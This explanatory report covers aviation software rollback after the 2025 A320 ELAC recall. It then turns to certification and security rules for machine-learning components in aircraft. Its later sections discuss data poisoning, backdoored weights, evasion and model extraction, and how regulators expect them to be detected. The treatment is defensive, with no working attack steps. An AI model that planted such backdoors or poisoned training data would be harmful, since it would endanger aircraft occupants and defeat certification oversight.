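The largest recent withdrawal of flight software did not involve machine learning. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air between Cancún and Newark when its nose pitched down. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the preliminary account of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was handing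 over to another. These computers move the surfaces that control pitch and roll.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to operators, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the vulnerability to ELAC B units running software standard L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move by itself and overload the aircraft's structure. The same day, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring affected aircraft to return to the previous standard, L103+, before their next flight with passengers.

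The job takes three working hours, according to the alert. Where both the computer and the aircraft supported data loading, mechanics loaded the older software into the two ELACs one after the other and checked the part number after each load. Otherwise, they had to replace the computers. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported about 6,000 affected aircraft, or 60% of the fleet in service, of which about 1,000 needed a hardware change. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 of them needed work.

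Many airlines did the work overnight. By the morning of 29 November, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to change. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. Airlines changed almost all the affected aircraft within three days, and Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 remained. Finding the suspected cause had taken four weeks.

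The cause is still uncertain. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, describes a bit flipped by a high-energy particle as the most likely trigger. The NTSB's account mentions only a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, and its investigation was still open in January 2026. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, the safety specialist Ladkin (2025) asked how a software change could fix a radiation problem, and suggested that the newer computers' hardware might be more sensitive or that L104 might contain a new reaction to some condition that a flipped bit could imitate. The alert supports a software explanation, because it exempts the same type of computer with any earlier software standard, but it does not describe the mechanism.

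Going back to the old version also meant giving up software that, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, was designed to protect against loss of control in flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, requires airlines to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft. It also allows approved standards later than L103+, so airlines are no longer tied to the old version.

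The case suggests that a fleet can return a learned component to an earlier version within days if that version is still approved, in stock and loadable at the aircraft, and that equipment mechanics cannot load in place takes longer. It also suggests that procedures and manuals have to revert along with the software. It provides no evidence about how a neural network would respond to a flipped bit, or about whether aircraft should use neural networks.

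### When the computer refuses to go back

Version counters, which stop rollback attacks, would have blocked this repair if the ELACs had treated L104 as the oldest acceptable version. But older software can also be unsafe. An earlier rule from the US Department of Transportation describes directives that forced airlines to replace older ELAC standards, such as L80, with newer ones. Regulators have therefore had to ban both old and new software for the same family of computers at different times.

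Suppose version 5 of the estimator's weights corrects a serious fault in version 4, so the supplier gives it security number 3. The helicopters install it and raise their stored minimum to 3. A month later, the supplier finds that version 5 has a worse fault. Version 4 is now the safer choice, but every computer rejects it because its security number is only 2.

One answer is a signed downgrade permission, a small file that makes a single exception:

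| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted version | Hash of version 4's manifest | Use of the permission to install version 3 |
| Condition | The stored minimum is exactly 3 | Use after a corrected version has raised the minimum |
| Aircraft | Serial numbers or a defined configuration | Use on helicopters that should keep version 5 |
| Signatures | Supplier and airline | Approval by one person with one stolen key |

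The computer installs version 4 but leaves its minimum security number at 3. Installing version 6, which has security number 4, raises the minimum and ends the permission to install version 4, even on a computer without a reliable clock. If the supplier lowered the minimum instead, the old weakness would stay open until someone remembered to raise the minimum again. A spare computer that missed version 6 would still accept the permission, so the airline also has to remove version 4 from its configuration lists.

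Alternatively, the supplier can reissue version 4's weights under a new part number with security number 3. The computers then need no special mechanism, but the supplier has to produce and release a new part during an emergency, and the label could mislead people into thinking the contents are new.

The A320 directive shows why the permission should include the aircraft's configuration. Airbus's alert covered older A320s with L104 only if they had the curved wingtips or a particular load-relief setting. A counter inside the computer cannot account for these differences, because an affected aircraft and an unaffected one may have identical computers.

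### Urgent fixes and slow approval

Airbus could act quickly because the authorities had already approved L103+. Reverting to an older version often won't remove a security flaw, since the older versions may share it. A correction must then be developed, verified and approved while attackers study the flaw, which can take more than a year, as it did with the Collins display. For a model with a backdoor, the correction could mean cleaning the data and retraining.

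In the meantime, the airline can block access to the flaw, for example by changing the rules in a gateway, or switch the function off and use its fallback. A supplier that expects to retrain regularly could also agree with the authority in advance on the data, tests and largest permitted change. The authority would then only have to confirm that the new weights met those terms. This would speed up routine improvements more than emergency fixes, because emergencies tend to involve problems that nobody foresaw when the terms were agreed.

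Regulators can shorten their own procedures, as the FAA did when it adopted its A320 directive without first inviting public comment because of the danger. The checks on the update file itself should not be rushed, and the signature check and second approval should stay in place, because an attacker could exploit the haste by sending a forged "emergency" update to mechanics working through the night. The people who hold the signing keys must therefore be reachable at any hour, including on holiday weekends. Airbus issued its alert on the Friday after Thanksgiving.

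### Staged release and mixed fleets

A routine update doesn't need to reach every aircraft at once. If an airline installs version 4 on five of its 100 helicopters first, a fault missed in testing affects only those five. The authority still has to approve the version before its first ordinary flight, so staged installation doesn't replace any of the evidence needed for approval.

A small first group can easily miss a rare fault. Five helicopters that each take off four times a day make 600 takeoffs in 30 days. If a fault appears in one takeoff out of 1,000, there is a 55% chance that none of them encounters it in that time. With 25 helicopters, the chance falls to 5%. Even when the fault occurs, someone has to compare the estimated weights with the true weights to notice it. The first group should include helicopters that work at high altitude, since that is where version 4 is supposed to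 differ.

The supplier can also test a frozen model without new flights. Because the estimator matches its ground version bit for bit, the supplier can run version 4 on thousands of takeoffs recorded while version 3 was installed and get exactly the outputs the helicopters would have produced with version 4. This does not test the installation or how crews react to the new estimates.

While an airline updates its fleet, some aircraft fly with the old version and others with the new one, and frequent retraining could make this permanent. If a supplier releases new weights every three months and an airline takes five months to update its fleet, two or three versions will always be in service. Each may have its own domain limits and manual pages, and a pilot may fly with different versions on the same day. The aircraft should store the version number with every recorded takeoff, or engineers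 will mix results from good and bad versions when they look for faults.

Three versions of the weights, two of the code and two types of computer already make 12 combinations. The supplier may have tested only five of them, and only those five belong in a configuration store. With collision avoidance, two aircraft from different airlines may also meet while running different versions, so the supplier has to test each new version against those still flying.

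Operators can easily overlook stored aircraft when an update is released or withdrawn. Aviation Week counted nearly 900 A320-family aircraft in storage at the time of the directive. A helicopter stored with version 4, for example, could miss both the release and the withdrawal of version 5. Before it flies again, its operator has to compare its software with the current approved list, because the list stored on board is as old as the software.

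## Which rules require this protection, and do they cover machine learning?

Aviation rules require companies to protect aircraft from tampering but mostly let them choose how. The certification rules do not specifically require a digital signature on a model's weights or a check of those weights at power-up. A supplier has to work out from general requirements which protections its model needs, then convince an authority that those protections are adequate.

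The documents differ in legal force. An EU regulation binds everyone it covers. A certification specification (CS) binds a manufacturer once EASA includes it in the rules for a particular aircraft type. An acceptable means of compliance (AMC) describes one way to meet a rule, and the applicant may propose another. Industry standards are not binding by themselves, but authorities recognise many of them as acceptable methods. RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE publish their security standards jointly, and each standard has two numbers. For example, DO-326A and ED-202A have essentially the same content.

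| Layer | Main documents | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | CS 25.1319, AMC 20-42, DO-326A/ED-202A, DO-356A/ED-203A | Designers of aircraft and equipment | Find security risks that could affect safety, reduce them and show that the protections work |
| Service | DO-355A/ED-204A, FAA advisory circulars 119-1 and 43-216 | Airlines and maintenance firms | Keep the protections working and control how staff handle software |
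| Organisations | Part-IS | Approved design, production, maintenance and operating organisations, among others | Manage security risks in their own computers and procedures |

### Certifying the aircraft

CS 25.1319 requires designers of large aeroplanes to identify, assess and reduce the safety risks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", meaning deliberate electronic use or disruption of the aircraft's systems without permission. They must also give operators instructions for maintaining the protections. EASA introduced the rule in a 2020 decision that also amended the specifications for helicopters.

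AMC 20-42 explains how to comply and recognises two standards. DO-326A sets out the process and DO-356A the methods. For the helicopter weight estimator, the assessment might proceed as follows:

1. The designer lists what needs protection, such as the weights, the manifest and the maintenance interface, and who can reach each of them.
2. The designer traces possible attacks. For example, malware on a maintenance laptop alters the weights, the computer accepts them, and the terrain-warning system receives too low a weight.
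3. The designer grades the harm and how difficult the attack would be. The worse the harm, the more difficult the attack has to be before the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is too high, the designer adds protections, such as a signature check in the receiving computer.
5. Testers try to defeat the protections with forged, outdated and malformed parts.

The protections have security assurance levels, which work like design assurance levels. Level 3, the most demanding, applies where an attack could do the most harm, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024).

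This process can deal with forged weights even though the rule does not mention them. However, an aircraft type generally has to meet the rules in force when its manufacturer applied for approval. A type approved decades ago does not have to meet CS 25.1319 unless a later design change makes it apply. An older airliner can therefore meet every rule that applies to it and still accept files from any data loader.

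In the United States, the FAA has imposed security requirements through special conditions written for individual projects. The Aerospace Industries Association describes these as matching CS 25.1319 and expected the FAA to issue an equivalent general rule in 2024. The FAA proposed one that August but had not made it final by the end of the year. The rule may have become final since then, so an applicant should check whether the current US airworthiness standards contain a section 25.1319. If they don't, special conditions still apply. The required protection is much the same either way, but with a general rule designers know what to expect before they start.

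### Keeping the protection working in service

A certified signature check is of little use if the airline leaves its data loaders unprotected. DO-355A, the security standard for aircraft in service, gives guidance on handling airborne software, ground equipment, network access points, digital certificates and incidents, and on training staff. It is the security standard that deals most directly with the route software takes from the airline's parts library to the aircraft.

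The FAA's advisory circular 119-1 explains how an airline can get approval for its aircraft network security programme, and circular 43-216 covers managing software during maintenance. Advisory circulars describe acceptable ways to comply with regulations but are not regulations themselves.

These documents can apply to machine learning without mentioning it. If a supplier delivers updated model weights as a loadable software part, the airline has to obtain, store, load and record them with the same care as any other part. The ARINC standards set the detailed requirements for signatures and loaders.

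### Securing the organisations

A certification project examines a design, but someone could alter a model on a computer outside the aircraft. Part-IS, the EU's information security rules for aviation organisations, covers those computers. It consists of two regulations. Regulation 2022/1645 covers design and production organisations and airports, while Regulation 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance firms and training organisations, among others. According to EASA, they apply from 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026 respectively.

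Each organisation must run an information security management system, a set of policies and procedures for finding and controlling risks. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), the guidance for design and production organisations, lists the main tasks. The organisation has to:

- identify everything it has that is exposed to security risks, and its connections with other organisations that could expose it to more;
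- assess and reduce those risks;
- detect security events and work out which of them affect aviation safety;
- report significant incidents and weaknesses to the authority, normally within 72 hours;
- check its own compliance and improve the system over time.

For a model supplier, these tasks also cover the training computers, the recorded takeoffs and the signing keys. EASA's 2024 concept paper provides the clearest link between Part-IS, a binding European rule, and model training. It gives data poisoning during development as an example of a risk that organisations must manage under Part-IS.

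The rules also extend indirectly to companies that hold no aviation approval. If a contractor labels runway images for a landing camera, the supplier has to consider that relationship in its risk assessment, even if no aviation inspector visits the contractor.

An organisation can apply for an exemption from most of Part-IS if it poses no security risk that could affect safety. The application must include an overview of the organisation's information systems and a summary of its risk assessment. A company that trains models for flight equipment would find it hard to show that it poses no such risk.

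Part-IS regulates how an organisation manages risk, but it sets no acceptance criteria for individual models. An inspector can ask who can change the training records and how the supplier would notice a change. The regulation does not specify how much evidence would show that a particular set of weights is free of backdoors.

### What EASA asks of machine learning

EASA's concept paper adds objectives specific to machine learning. Its second issue, from March 2024, is guidance and not law, but EASA can apply it to a project through a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant and the agency will settle a particular question. It contains three security objectives:

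- **IS-01:** identify the security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning.
- **IS-02:** document how the design will reduce those risks.
- **IS-03:** verify that the protections work well enough.

For IS-01, EASA suggests considering poisoning, evasion and probing by queries, and warns that probing can lead to extraction of the model. Its provisions for organisations add denial of service. The Aerospace Industries Association has a partly different list. Applied to the weight estimator, the threats would look like this:

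| Threat | Example | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Someone alters the recorded takeoffs before training | Both |
| Evasion | Someone slightly disturbs the sensor readings to cause a large error | EASA |
| Probing by queries, or an "oracle" attack | Someone runs a copied model on thousands of invented takeoffs to find its weak spots | EASA |
| Denial of service | Someone supplies inputs that take unusually long to process | EASA |
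| Extracting the deployed model | Someone obtains a copy of the model and studies it to work out how to influence the next training run | Both |
| Bypassing | Someone creates conditions in which the aircraft does not use the model at all | Aerospace Industries Association |

How much each threat matters depends on the model. The estimator's calculation takes about the same time for any input, so inputs meant to slow it down should do little harm. Bypassing is more realistic, because false readings outside the permitted range would make the computer discard the estimate. The crew would then return to the traditional pessimistic sum, which is inconvenient but safe.

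IS-03 is the hardest of the three objectives to meet. EASA suggests STRIP, for example, to check a model's resistance to poisoning before it enters service. But STRIP was designed for classifiers, and it can only flag inputs that contain the trigger, which the tester doesn't know. If it flagged nothing, that would therefore be weak evidence that the estimator has not been poisoned.

EASA states that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that protection for machine-learning systems may weaken faster than protection for conventional technology. It therefore wants machine-learning systems to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

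Under EASA's rules, an applicant may add a safety net, such as a simple backup, to make up for incomplete evidence about training or explainability, but not for unmet security objectives. For example, the supplier of an aircraft weight estimator could add a check that rejects any estimate below the combined weight of the empty aircraft, fuel and crew, but would still have to assess who could tamper with the model.

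EASA asks applicants to assess a pretrained model's intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance, documentation, licence and required development level before reusing it. The list does not include checking whether someone could have planted a backdoor. The general objective IS-01 should cover this risk, but an applicant who works only from the reuse checklist could miss it.

The concept paper also limits how critical a learned component may be. EASA will not initially accept machine-learning constituents that contain items at assurance level A or B. Designers can sometimes develop an item at a lower level because an independent item backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning constituent. A supplier therefore cannot add a conventional backup to a level B network and have the network accepted at level C. EASA intends to revisit the limit as experience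 grows.

### Are altered weights and update loading covered?

The concept paper requires configuration management, which means identifying each item, controlling changes to it, and keeping it reproducible and retrievable. EASA's suggested list of items to control includes the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transform the data. The list does not mention weights, so an applicant has to infer that the configuration management objective covers them because it applies to all the life-cycle data of the machine-learning constituent.

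The security and configuration objectives do not mention loading either. For the deployed model, the paper refers developers to the existing rules for airborne software, which do cover loading. The software standard DO-178C requires controls on loading and a way to detect corrupted or partly loaded software. Those provisions deal with accidental faults, so suppliers and airlines have to rely on the security rules for deliberate changes.

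| Event | How the documents cover it |
|---|---|
| A transfer breaks off and leaves half the weights in place | Explicitly, in the software standard |
| A mechanic installs the wrong version | Explicitly, through part numbers and maintenance guidance |
| An intruder loads forged weights | Through the general duty in CS 25.1319 and the guidance for aircraft in service |
| An employee alters the weights before the supplier signs them | Through the general duties in Part-IS |
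| Someone poisons the training data | By name in EASA's non-binding paper, and through Part-IS as EASA interprets it |

EASA also expects to need new guidance on which AI-related data belong to the type design, the approved description of an aircraft or part. If a model's weights are part of the type design, a supplier who changes even one of them has changed the design and must go through the approval process for changes. The paper also anticipates new guidance on classifying such changes as minor or major.

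### Rules and standards still in draft

In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association warned that the groups writing machine-learning standards were addressing unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. Its cybersecurity subcommittee, with a chair from GE Aerospace and a vice-chair from Boeing, wanted the first issue of the new standard to cover protection against attacks. The subcommittee argued that without this coverage, applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, and authorities could then not approve those systems.

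The standard is ED-324, also known as ARP6983, from the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE. In August 2025, a year and a half after the warning, the committee's draft still excluded information security from the first issue. It also limited that issue to frozen models trained by supervised learning, at level C or below.

The committee did, however, approve a new subgroup on information security in July 2025, whose first tasks included identifying gaps in existing guidance. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a separate report on security concerns for AI-based systems. Both this report and ED-324 are drafts with a target date of 31 December 2026. ED-324's target date slipped from June 2026 after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The group's next meeting is on 7 December.

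Turning a report on concerns into a standard can also take years. The committee published its general statement of concerns about machine learning in 2021, and the resulting standard is still a draft more than five years later. Security requirements may take less time because the group can build on DO-326A and DO-356A, but the first issue of ED-324 will probably not include them.

EASA is writing rules at the same time:

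| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| Rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still due in September |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |

In NPA 2025-07, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act does not regulate aircraft directly, but it requires future aviation rules to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account. A second proposal would apply the NPA's general framework to the regulations of individual aviation domains, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation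 is now open*.

The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* base the rulemaking on Issue 2 of the concept paper, so the current guidance gives some idea of what the rules will contain. How they will treat security is less clear. Ryan describes the first proposal as covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and does not list security as a separate subject. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do include measures against poisoned data and tampered pretrained components.

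iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard that may help to fill the gap by providing objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. The standard is not specific to aviation, so EASA or an applicant would have to show that the criteria suit flight equipment.

### Do the existing rules suffice for a frozen model?

People who think these rules cover machine learning can point out that a frozen model is a file. The aircraft computer verifies its signature and hash as it would any other file's, and the model cannot change itself in flight. In their presentation of the draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE similarly treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or not. The Aerospace Industries Association accepts that existing processes will largely deal with the risks that machine learning shares with other software,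 such as flaws in the code that reads external data.

General rules can also cover threats discovered after the rules were written. Researchers first showed in 2025 that an ordinary compiler can activate a hidden backdoor. A regulation that listed specific threats in 2024 would have omitted this attack, but a duty to find and reduce all security risks to safety covers it.

The Aerospace Industries Association says that current guidance gives no protection against data poisoning during training, and that existing standards may help to secure the onboard application but cannot protect the aircraft completely. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace each piece of code to a requirement and question any code that has none. Reviewers cannot trace individual weights this way, so a malicious change made during training is hard to spot.

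EASA's position lies between the two. It considers CS 25.1319 and its helicopter counterparts still valid for AI-based systems, provided that it and the standards bodies develop additional means of compliance. It plans to use special conditions and certification review items for the first applications. Applicants can therefore get approval before the new standards are ready, contrary to the association's more pessimistic warning, but each must negotiate what evidence will be enough.

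The existing rules, where they apply, are adequate for changes made to a model after the supplier signs it. They require protection against forged files, and engineers know how to provide and test that protection. Older aircraft that do not have to meet these rules may lack it, which is as much a problem for conventional software as for machine learning.

The rules create a duty to address changes made before signing but give no accepted way to show that a supplier has fulfilled it. Suppose two suppliers identify poisoning as a risk. One runs a backdoor detector on the finished model and finds nothing. The other signs its data, records every step of the build and has a second team repeat the training. The second supplier has much better evidence, but neither CS 25.1319 nor Part-IS ranks the two approaches, and an authority with little experience of machine learning might accept either.

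A future standard should therefore specify records and independent checks of the training process, and rely less on a clean result from a detector. The supplier of the weight estimator could propose such evidence to EASA now, in a certification review item. Its network is small enough for a second team to repeat the training exactly.
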